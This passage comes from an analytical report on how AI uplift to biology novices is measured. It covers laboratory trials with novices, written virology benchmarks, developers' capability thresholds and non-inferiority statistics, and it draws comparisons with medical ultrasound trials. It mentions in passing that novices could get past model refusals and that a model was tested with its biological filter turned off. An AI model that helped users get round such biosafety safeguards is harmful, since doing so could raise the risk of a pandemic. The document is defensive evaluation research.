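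Classifying people by their last attempt may also inflate the figure. A participant might start with the right materials, make a mistake by hand, wrongly blame the materials and switch to others. The table would list this as a planning failure, although the original problem was manual. Only people who failed could be misclassified this way, so any such errors would raise the success rate. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 29 people, with a rough 95% range of 24% to 59%.

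We can still estimate how many successes the bad plans may have prevented. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes among the 77 people with models, or 32%, against 18% in the control group. If the 31 people with bad plans would have failed anyway, the number stays at 12. On these figures, bad planning prevented between zero and about 13 successes. Even with 25 successes, the model group's success rate would be less than twice the control group's, and this comparison favors the model group because it corrects the plans in that group only.

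Bad advice can explain why people with models failed, but it explains why the two groups did not differ only if the control group had fewer bad plans or would have gained less from good ones. An experiment could test whether bad plans or poor manual skill caused the failures by giving a correct plan to a random half of the novices. If most of that half then succeeded, planning was the barrier, and if they still failed, manual skill was.

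When a model fails to help a novice, it is also hard to tell whether the cause was bad advice or bad questions. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in tests of biological knowledge, using the correct technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A model can therefore score above virologists on a test and still mislead a novice who describes the same problem badly.

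### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

A week before the reanalysis, SecureBio argued more broadly against the idea that inexperience keeps people safe, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). In the post, “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. The post estimates that manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without; following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months; adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years; and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years.

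Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier to novices, but they argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it and that people wrongly treat the whole range of misuse as a single obstacle. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter the annual engineering-biology competition iGEM, and amateurs who work in community laboratories or at home.

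Some people who have watched novices at work support the opposing view. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who see skill as a main barrier, argue that people typically acquire tacit knowledge only through years of practice. The examples from SecureBio don't fully answer this argument, because students who earn a degree or enter a competition usually have teachers, classmates and a working laboratory, all sources of tacit knowledge that a person working alone would lack.

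The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, and they say the result challenges that assumption. But fewer than one in five people in either group managed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus. Some failed because they lacked a good plan, but 17 people with models had a workable plan for the DNA and still failed. The barrier is probably low for some techniques but still high, after 156 hours, for a whole sequence of them.

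This disagreement affects where the threshold should be set. If Jia and colleagues are right that foundational skills are enough for some kinds of harm, a novice would become dangerous well before matching an expert, and a threshold set at parity would be crossed too late. If expert judgement is needed, parity is closer to the right level, but a written test can measure only the part of that judgement that people can put into words.

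### Smaller laboratory studies

Before Active Site's results came out, the main public evidence from a laboratory was a pilot at Los Alamos. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half of them to use OpenAI's o1 model in addition to the internet. The task was a routine three-day procedure in which harmless bacteria make a protein.

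On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day. If the model had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. The researchers call the results consistent with uplift but say the study was too small to establish it.

The second attempts are harder to interpret. When participants got stuck, a specialist gave them brief guidance, so their later success reflects human help as well as the model or the internet. The control group's figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but gives the total as three out of five. Four out of five succeeded with the model, so the model group's lead after two attempts was either one person or two.

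The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. An earlier version used a model that could talk and interpret video, but the model kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but users then complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. A written test would not reveal either problem, because the people taking it aren't using equipment or running an experiment.

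The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more positive. In its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says its internal studies show that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. But the report gives no number of participants, success rate or control group for this, and novices in Active Site's control group also succeeded at some hard tasks. Without a comparison, the finding shows that novices with a model can succeed, but not whether they succeeded because of the model.

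AISI adds that people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The model's help might have been effective, but it might equally be that determined people both ask more questions and do better work, or that people who get further have more to ask about. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of interaction and success.

In AISI's strongest result, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute checked its marking scheme by having some procedures carried out in a laboratory, which makes this better evidence than most written tests. It still shows only that the non-experts could write a procedure that would work if a skilled person carried it out.

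AISI also found that in mid-2025 models overtook experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from pictures. Active Site's participants with AI access had models from about that time, but many never uploaded an image, so this ability could not have improved their results.

### Would newer models do better?

Active Site's results are for models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the older models made in the DNA task, and they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift.

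The comparison tests only the advice, and no novices used it in a laboratory. It also focuses on a step where the researchers could check the answer and already knew that the older models had failed. Newer models might still give poor advice at other steps, especially those where the right action depends on what the user sees on the bench. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that at least one cause of failure in 2025 has weakened.

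There appears to be no published laboratory trial that tests novices with 2026 models or measures how much any model helps experts. Laboratory trials lag behind model releases because they are slow and expensive. According to METR, Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new leading models while the trial was under way. One proposal, made in METR's post, is to run such trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any one model, and use the results to check what cheaper written tests predict.

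Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the first results, then asked them about a repeat of the trial in 2026. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence, or about five people in a group of 77 instead of four. For 2030, the median was 11%. These forecasts predate the reanalysis, and the forecasters may have anchored too heavily on a result that included so few successes. Parry and colleagues note that models have been improving on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

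The survey also asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 5% of those without. Given that result, they estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, at 0.7%, up from 0.3%. They thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would little more than double the risk, which is a reason not to treat the ratio of success rates in a trial as a ratio of risks.

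METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A repeat of the trial on the same scale, with about 75 people in each group, would detect such a rise roughly four times in five if 6.6% of the control group succeeded, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

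## What does the comparison measure when the model alone beats both groups?

A model's advice may already be the answer on a written test, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to turn it into physical work. Zhang and colleagues found that the best model working alone often scored higher than novices with models. On molecular biology it scored 49.2%, compared with 32.5% for experts and 25.3% for novices with models. On LAB-Bench it scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices with models.

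A novice who pasted every molecular biology question into the best model and submitted its answers could have expected to beat the experts by about 17 percentage points. The researchers gave the models only the questions, with no worked examples.

Part of the gap comes from using the best model for comparison. The researchers could identify that model once they had all the scores, but participants had to choose among models without knowing which was strongest. On the human pathogen test, Zhang and colleagues also report that the models alone averaged 41.1%, almost the same as the 41.3% scored by novices with models.

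On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1% and the average model scored 10.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. That may be true, but the sample was so small that the 95% range for the novices' score is about 10% to 53%, and some of the questions were available online.

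### How novices lose correct answers

A simple formula separates the model's contribution from the novice's. Let M be the share of questions that the model alone answers correctly. Let c be the share of those questions that novices with the model also get right, and k the share of the remaining questions that they get right even though the model alone does not. Then

NM = cM + k(1 − M).

A novice who copies every answer from the model has c = 1 and k = 0, so NM equals M. To beat the model, novices must correct more of its wrong answers than the number of right answers they reject. That is difficult for people who answer about 5% of questions correctly without help.

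On molecular biology, novices using a model scored 25.3% (NM), and the best model alone scored 49.2% (M). The share of the model's correct answers that the novices also got right (c) was therefore at most 0.253/0.492, or 51%, and it was lower if they corrected any of the model's errors. The same calculation gives at most 70% for LAB-Bench. Novices may have lost the other correct answers by choosing a weaker model, asking the question badly, or rejecting a right answer when they saw it.

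NM can therefore rise while the model stays the same. If the novices had kept two thirds of the best model's correct answers on molecular biology, they would have scored about 33% and matched the experts. A short training course or an instruction to copy the model's answer might have raised their score that much. Under a parity criterion, a developer would then report that the model had crossed the threshold, although the only change was in how the novices used it.

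### Too little trust and too much

According to the labels on participants' written reflections, 83.1% of those with models tried to verify a model's output, 80.5% asked for direct answers to key questions, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These percentages match counts out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once.

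Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and people may have deferred more on questions where the model's answer was clear and correct. But the formula predicts this pattern when a model is much more accurate than its user. A novice who checks an answer without the knowledge to judge it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found a similar pattern in other tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination outperformed both when the person was better. The losses appeared in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something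 had better results. Choosing the true statements on a virology test is closer to a decision task. Most of the experiments predate today's chatbots, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for its size in biology.

The overconfidence of Zhang and colleagues' participants suggests that novices can also trust a model too much. Copying the model's answers is still a good strategy on a written test, because a wrong answer loses the points for only one question. But in Active Site's laboratory trial, a novice who followed wrong advice about materials could fail a whole task. A novice who trusts the model completely can score higher on a test without being any better at the work.

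If all the participants copied the model's answers, a film graduate and a virologist would get the same score, and the trial would measure only the model, at greater expense than testing it alone. If they don't copy, the trial also measures their judgement about when to trust the model. Scale AI concludes from the study that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on its capability. That is reasonable, but a developer assessing the danger from a determined attacker shouldn't be much reassured that novices ignored correct answers, because an attacker could learn to copy them.

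### Parity becomes easier as models improve

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 led with 43.8% when SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test in 2025.

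In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than every expert who had taken the virology, human pathogen or molecular biology test, though many of those experts had answered only some of the questions. The table compares its scores with those from Zhang and colleagues' study. The last column gives E/M. If novices corrected none of GPT-5.5's errors, they would have to keep this share of its correct answers to match the experts.

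| Test | Experts without models | Novices with 2025 models | GPT-5.5 alone | Share novices must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 22.2% | 27.7% | 52.0% | 43% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 41.3% | 64.7% | 48% |
| Molecular biology | 32.5% | 25.3% | 56.2% | 58% |

The columns don't cover identical sets of questions, since Zhang and colleagues used only 60 of the 322 virology questions, but the differences are still large enough to matter. Novices could lose half of GPT-5.5's correct answers and still score above the virologists' average. They would have to use the model quite badly to fall short, so matching the virologists on this test would be weak evidence of how well they used it.

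### OpenAI's tests of the model alone

Developers often leave out the novices and compare the model directly with experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes four such tests for the High threshold, which concerns help to novices. OpenAI hypothesizes that wet-lab ability, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main things novices lack, so it tests whether a model can supply that knowledge.

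The first test is the Virology Capabilities Test. In the second, ProtocolQA, each question describes a published laboratory procedure with an error added and the failed result, and the test-taker must correct the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder and more realistic. The third is an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions about obscure practical knowledge that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific. For the fourth, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used and introduced realistic mistakes.

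| Test | Expert baseline | Astra's original score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, 322 questions | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80%, the experts' consensus score | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

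These baselines are higher than the average expert's score. Experts averaged 22.1% on the virology test, about nine points below OpenAI's baseline. The consensus score on the tacit knowledge test uses the experts' most common answer to each question, so it is closer to a team's score than an individual's. The baselines also depend on few people. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third-best and fourth-best scores, so replacing one or two strong scientists could change the baseline considerably.

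One of the four results depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge that the model has, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra's score corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, or 54 (90%) with refusals counted as correct, so it declined 16 questions or avoided answering them fully. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. Ten correct answers among the 16 would have brought it to the 80% line, which seems likely unless it declined the hardest questions. OpenAI's adjustment is therefore probably right to put Astra above the line, though 90% is a generous estimate.

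On the adjusted scores, Astra passed three of the four tests, missing only ProtocolQA, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High "precautionarily". Later in September, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the scores it lists, both passed only the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, and Sol missed the tacit knowledge threshold by less than a point. OpenAI also treated both as High.

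A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a miss, in line with OpenAI's view that its tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI also says that wet-lab studies could eventually change its conclusion about the High threshold. The expert baseline works as a warning level, and OpenAI does not claim to have observed novices performing like experts.

### From the model's score to the novice's

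If the model beats experts, it still takes several assumptions to conclude that a novice with the model matches them, and each assumption can be wrong in either direction.

| Assumption | The inference overstates novices' ability if | It understates their ability if |
|---|---|---|
| Novices get the answers that the model gave in testing | they leave out details or use the wrong terms | they ask follow-up questions, compare models or find better prompts |
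| Novices use the correct answers they get | they reject them or can't choose between conflicting ones | they also catch some of the model's errors |
| The model helps novices as freely as it answered the test | safeguards block their requests | they get past refusals that the test counted as failures |
| The expert baseline is fair | the experts had too little time or motivation | the developer used an unusually strong expert |
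| The questions represent the work | the work also requires manual skill and equipment | the questions are harder than the problems novices would meet |

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the second assumption for Astra. Their novices scored 51% as high as the best model on molecular biology and 70% as high on LAB-Bench. If novices using Astra did equally well relative to its original score of 55.8% on the virology test, they would score between 29% and 39%. OpenAI's threshold of 31% is within that range, so they might miss it even though Astra alone beats it by almost 25 points. They would clearly pass if the threshold were the virologists' mean of 22.1%.

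This estimate comes from two tests and models released in 2025, so it is only a rough guide. Later models handle badly worded questions better, which should help novices keep more of the correct answers. The estimate still suggests that a model needs a large lead over the experts before a developer can infer anything about novices, and that the lead required depends on how people use the model.

A written test can't show whether its questions represent the work. If it leaves out the hardest part of a task, raising the expert baseline won't correct the omission.

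### Saturation and Epoch AI's criticism

A test is saturated when models score so well that it can no longer distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard of models' scores, partly to detect when tests become saturated.

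In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the testing practices of eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the three most common public sets largely saturated, except for the Virology Capabilities Test, which they also thought the most informative about real risk because it focuses on practical laboratory knowledge.

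Ho and Berg argue that a model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions on such tests probably adds little to the danger. A model that answers them well may or may not help an amateur build a weapon, because the tests omit manual skill, access to a laboratory and other practical obstacles. They conclude that the tests do not provide strong evidence that amateurs could succeed with a model's help.

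They are particularly doubtful about ProtocolQA, because its errors are artificial and a real attacker could look up the correct published procedure. OpenAI's open-ended version makes the questions harder but doesn't remove this objection. The one test that Astra failed therefore has a doubtful connection to the threat, which is another reason not to take much reassurance from that failure.

Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The tests had not shown that the model was dangerous, but they no longer gave good grounds for ruling out that it was. Question sets are also cheap enough to run on every new model, and their results are comparable across companies and over time. Laboratory trials are too slow for a company that has to decide before release, so a quick test that sometimes raises a false alarm can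 be worth having.

That argument is weaker once every leading model passes the test. SecureBio reports that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the virology test, already above the 31% pass mark that OpenAI used for Astra almost two years later. Models can still score higher on the test, so it can show that Astra knows more than earlier models. But the pass mark no longer separates them, so passing it adds little to what a developer already knew.

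OpenAI has acknowledged part of this problem. It says the tacit knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close, and it is considering retiring both. It doesn't explain why TroubleshootingBench would be near saturation when Astra scored 48.4% on it. If OpenAI retired both tests without replacing them, Astra would have one pass and one miss on the remaining tests that concern novices.

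The new biology tests in the Astra report are for the Critical threshold and cover abilities such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. OpenAI set three of the four pass marks with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra passed none of the tests. These tests may help OpenAI judge what a model could add to an expert's work, but they can't show whether a novice could use the laboratory advice Astra already gives.

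## How could parity with experts be tested soundly?

A developer that wants to know whether novices with a model match experts has to measure both groups, because tests of the model alone leave out the novice. The usual analysis tests whether the two average scores differ significantly, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the novices matched the experts.

A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two groups perform equally. A small study rarely produces strong evidence against that assumption, even when the groups differ. Suppose experts answer 30% of questions correctly, novices with a model answer 15% correctly, and a study collects 40 independent answers from each group. More than six in ten such studies would find no significant difference. A developer that counted a non-significant result as parity would therefore find parity more often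 by testing fewer people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against this reading, because a non-significant result means little without information about the study's power and precision.

A confidence interval is more informative about parity than a finding of no significant difference, as a trial of lung scans shows. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025), a nurse, respiratory therapist or medical assistant with AI guidance scanned each of 176 patients who were short of breath, and an expert without AI scanned the same patient. Of the AI-guided scans, 98.3% were good enough for diagnosis, with "no statistically significant difference" from the experts' scans. The experts led by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 5.0, so the data make a lead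 of more than 5 points unlikely. Whether that amounts to parity depends on how large a shortfall would matter.

### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the novices fall short of the experts by an amount that matters, and concludes parity only if the data contradict this. It has four steps:

1. Before collecting data, fix a margin, Δ, the largest shortfall that would still count as parity.
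2. Estimate the experts' lead, E − NM.
3. Calculate the upper confidence limit for that lead. With n independent answers per group and a one-sided error of 5%, it is U = (E − NM) + 1.645 × √[(E(1 − E) + NM(1 − NM))/n].
4. Conclude parity only if U is below Δ.

Suppose experts score 30%, novices with the model score 28%, and the study counts a lead of less than 5 points for the experts as parity. With 300 answers per group, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the experts' lead, U, is about 8.1 points, so the study can't conclude parity. With 1,500 answers per group and the same scores, U is about 4.7 points, so the study can conclude parity.

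The choice of margin is a judgement about how large a difference matters, and too wide a margin can make the test worthless. Unaided novices scored 17.1 points below virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so with a margin of 18 points and enough data, novices could pass with a useless model. A margin of 5 points would require them to close at least 71% of the gap. But on a task where unaided novices trail experts by only 4 points, they could pass with the same 5-point margin without any help from the model. It therefore makes sense to set the margin as a share of the gap between experts and unaided novices (E − N), estimated from pilot data on both groups.

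Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the verdict they want. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, novices with models led the virologists by 5.5 points, so E − NM was −5.5. Suppose the novices gave 119 answers, each person's answers had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, and the virologists' average was exact. U would then be about 4.3 points, so the novices would pass with a 5-point margin and fail with a 3-point one. If the virologists' average instead had a standard error of 3 points, which is an invented figure, U would rise to 5.4 and the novices would fail with either margin. Even a pass would not correct for the extra time the novices had.

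### How many answers, and how many people?

The number of independent answers needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [E(1 − E) + NM(1 − NM)] / (Δ − d)².

Here d is the experts' true lead, z₁ depends on the error rate, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of passing if the true lead is d. For a one-sided error rate of 5%, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. If both groups truly score 30% and the margin is 5 points, n is 6.18 × 0.42/0.0025, or about 1,040.

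| Assumption changed | Independent answers per group |
|---|---|
| None | 1,040 |
| Margin of 10 points | 260 |
| Margin of 2.5 points | 4,150 |
| One-sided error of 2.5% | 1,320 |
| Novices truly score 32% | 540 |
| Novices truly score 28% | 2,830 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of participants needed. With the original margin, the number nearly triples if novices using the model truly score 2 points below experts, a shortfall the margin allows, because the true difference is then closer to the margin.

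These figures assume that every answer comes from a different person. If people answer several questions each, the study needs more answers by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which also widened the ranges for Zhang and colleagues' scores. If the correlation ρ is 0.1 and each person answers 20 questions (m = 20), each group needs about 3,000 answers from 151 people. Asking 60 questions each reduces the number of people to 120. Adding more questions helps less and less, and the number of people needed never falls below about 104, because more questions can't make up for sampling too few people.

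Experts are scarce, and recruiting extra novices only partly compensates. On the same assumptions, a study with 50 experts, the number in OpenAI's 2024 study, could not test parity within a 5-point margin with 80% power, however many questions they answered and however many novices took part. With 50 people in each group answering 20 questions each, the narrowest workable margin is about 9 points. The median uplift study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants in total, so a study of typical size can test parity only within a wide margin.

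### A failed test doesn't show a shortfall

If novices and experts both have a true score of 30%, a study with 100 independent answers per group has only about a 19% chance of passing the test with a 5-point margin, so most such studies would fail to show parity that exists.

In medicine, this strictness protects patients from a worse method being declared as good as the old one, but for a capability threshold the more serious mistake is to miss parity. If a developer had to add safeguards only after novices passed a non-inferiority test, it could avoid them by running a study too small to show parity.

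A sound test should also require evidence for the reassuring conclusion. Let L be the lower confidence limit for the experts' lead, calculated by subtracting the error term in step 3 instead of adding it. There are then three possible results.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| U is below Δ | Novices with the model match experts, within the margin |
| L is above Δ | Novices with the model fall short of experts by more than the margin |
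| Neither | The study can't tell |

The third case needs a default decision, as it did when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4. If the developer must apply safeguards unless L is above the margin, running a small study no longer helps it avoid them. Showing a real shortfall takes about as many answers as showing parity. If experts truly score 30% and novices with the model 20%, a study needs about 915 independent answers per group for an 80% chance that L will be above 5 points.

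*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. For a parity test, that means stating which results would establish parity and which would exclude it. The standard also asks developers to state what evidence would prove their report's conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. McCaslin and colleagues designed it mainly for question sets that a model answers alone. It covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could comply fully and still report a study too small to support a conclusion.

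The 2026 trial guidelines would make parity harder to declare. They recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about what AI causes, because false findings in a young field can set bad precedents. With a one-sided error of 0.5%, the example above would need about 1,960 answers per group instead of 1,040. This strictness suits a claim that AI makes workers more productive better than it suits a warning that a model has reached a dangerous level.

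### Ultrasound trials

Medical researchers have already run trials that compare novices who use AI with experts who do not. One of the best, *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age* (Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a novice with AI could estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced as accurately as a trained sonographer.

The researchers enrolled 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Sonographers dated each pregnancy with a scan in the first three months, the most reliable reference available to the study. Each woman returned on a randomly chosen date between 14 and 27 weeks. A novice with one day of training moved a cheap handheld probe across her abdomen in set sweeps, without seeing the images, and the AI software estimated the age of the pregnancy. A credentialed sonographer then measured the same fetus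 on a high-quality machine. Neither knew the result of the first scan, and the novice could not consult the sonographer.

Before the trial, Stringer and colleagues consulted specialists in both countries and set a margin of 2 days. They tested for equivalence, which is slightly more demanding than non-inferiority because the difference must stay within the margin in both directions. The novices' estimates were wrong by 3.2 days on average and the sonographers' by 3.0, a difference of 0.2 days. The 95% range for that difference was −0.1 to 0.5 days, far inside the margin.

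Healio's *AI-enhanced, portable ultrasound tool reliably measures gestational age* (2024) printed this range without the minus sign, as 0.1 to 0.5. The misprinted range would still have shown equivalence, even though it would also have shown a lead for the sonographers, because a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter.

Testing both methods on each woman prevents either group from getting easier cases by chance. It can also reduce the number of cases needed, because some patients are hard for everyone and that difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The same applies to written questions. If experts' and novices' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier example needs about 730 answers per group instead of 1,040.

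The early scan also gave both groups a standard that did not depend on the sonographers' later measurements. If the researchers had scored novices by how closely they agreed with the sonographers, the sonographers would have been right by definition, so novices could never have beaten them and would have lost marks for being right when a sonographer was wrong.

AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports a similar finding from a team led by Google Research. In one American and one African setting, a model's estimates from novices' ultrasound sweeps were non-inferior to standard clinical estimates.

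These results cover one measurement, and the software does most of the interpretation. Healio describes an editorial in which the obstetrician Alexis Gimovsky and colleagues urged caution about harder uses of ultrasound, such as checking a fetus's anatomy. Novices with AI can match sonographers at dating a pregnancy without being as good at the rest of the job.

### Equal on the main tasks, behind on the hard ones

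A heart-scan trial shows how parity can depend on which tasks researchers count. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, recruited eight nurses with no ultrasound experience. After half a day of training and some practice, each nurse scanned 30 patients with AI guidance, and experts scanned the same 240 patients without it. Five cardiologists judged the scans without knowing who had made them.

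All the nurses' and experts' scans were good enough for the four main assessments, which included the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. A test can't reveal a difference in skill when both groups score 100%, but the more detailed results do show one. The table covers three of the ten standard views and gives the share of recordings that the cardiologists considered good enough to interpret.

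| View of the heart | Nurses with AI | Experts without AI | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-axis, at the papillary muscles | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.1 points |
| Apical two-chamber | 82.5% | 98.3% | 15.8 points |
| The large vein entering the heart from below | 77.5% | 98.3% | 20.8 points |

Trost and colleagues call their trial a non-inferiority study, but its main test compared the nurses with a fixed goal, that more than 80% of their scans would be adequate. It set no margin for how far the nurses could fall behind the experts, so they could meet the goal and still be well behind. The nurses trailed the experts by more than 5 points on seven of the ten views.

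The company that makes the software funded the trial, and two of the researchers co-founded the company. The trial also had no group of nurses working without AI, so it can't show how much the software contributed. Trost and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite earlier research in which unassisted novices did worse.

*Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*, a trial of emergency abdominal scans, did include such a group. It randomly assigned 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency technicians to work with or without AI guidance. Each participant scanned the same ten healthy people in the same order, with three minutes per scan. This design isolates the effect of the guidance, while Trost's shows how close the guided nurses came to experts. A full study of parity needs to compare guided novices with both unguided novices and experts.

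Good images are also only a step towards good care, because a cardiologist still has to make the diagnosis. According to *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI guidance for ultrasound, most studies measure whether experts consider the images adequate. Uplift studies face the same problem when they measure the quality of a written plan instead of the result of carrying it out.

### A design for uplift studies

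A sound uplift study would include novices and experts and randomly assign half of each group to use the model. Including unaided novices shows whether the task separates trained from untrained people. Including experts with the model shows whether it helps them more or less than it helps novices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that measuring that difference precisely takes about four times as many participants as measuring a single effect of the same size, because there are twice as many groups and each has to be twice as large.

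Novices and experts should do the same tasks with the same time, pay and resources, except that only the novices get the model. If experts can't spare as much time as novices, the researchers can give both groups the shorter limit, or record everyone's best answer at fixed points and choose in advance which point to compare. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for the control group. Otherwise, a convenient interface might produce part of the gain.

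The tasks should have several levels of difficulty, with a margin for each level. Novices can appear to match experts on tasks where experts score nearly 100%, because the test leaves no room to score higher, or on tasks so hard that both groups fail. A small pilot with both groups would identify such tasks before researchers pay for a full trial. Averaging across levels could hide a large shortfall on the hardest tasks, as the heart scans show, and those may be the tasks where a shortage of experts has given the most protection.

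In the laboratory, experts also need to face the same obstacles as the novices. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an easy procedure harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. These obstacles might reveal what a model adds, but they could also stop an expert from completing the procedure. Before Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their pilot, one technician checked that the task worked with the materials supplied, but a parity test needs a success rate from a group of experts.

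Graders should not know who produced an answer or whether that person had the model. The guidelines recommend removing identifying information, shuffling the answers and checking that graders agree with one another, for example by requiring a reliability score above 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Blinding is difficult for written work because the prose style may reveal that a model was used. Short structured answers reduce this problem, and physical results, such as a sample that works or doesn't, avoid most of it. All groups need the same marking scheme, and it should not reward length or polish, since that would favour anyone who pastes in a model's answer.

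Before the first participant starts, researchers should publicly register the main outcome, the margin, the sample size and the exclusion rules. Under the guidelines, a study's abstract should also state whether it tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. This would make it harder for researchers to test whether novices beat experts, find no significant difference and then present the result as parity. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them turn out better. Most of the advice, though, comes from fields with long experience of trials.

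Some tasks are too sensitive to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. For a parity test, that body could confirm that the developer fixed the margin before seeing the results.

### When the control group uses AI

People without the model may still get help from AI, which would make the comparison understate what the model adds. In the invented example used earlier to compare the four measures, a model raised novices' success from 10% to 30% and experts' from 40% to 60%. If a quarter of each control group secretly uses an equally good model, the measured scores change as follows.

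| Measure | Clean control groups | A quarter use a model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without the model (N) | 10% | 15% |
| Experts without the model (E) | 40% | 45% |
| Gain for novices (NM − N) | 20 points | 15 points |
| Experts' lead (E − NM) | 10 points | 15 points |
| Gap closure | 67% | 50% |

The model appears less helpful, and novices using it appear further from parity with experts, although the model hasn't changed. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, and a larger study only measures the wrong quantity more precisely.

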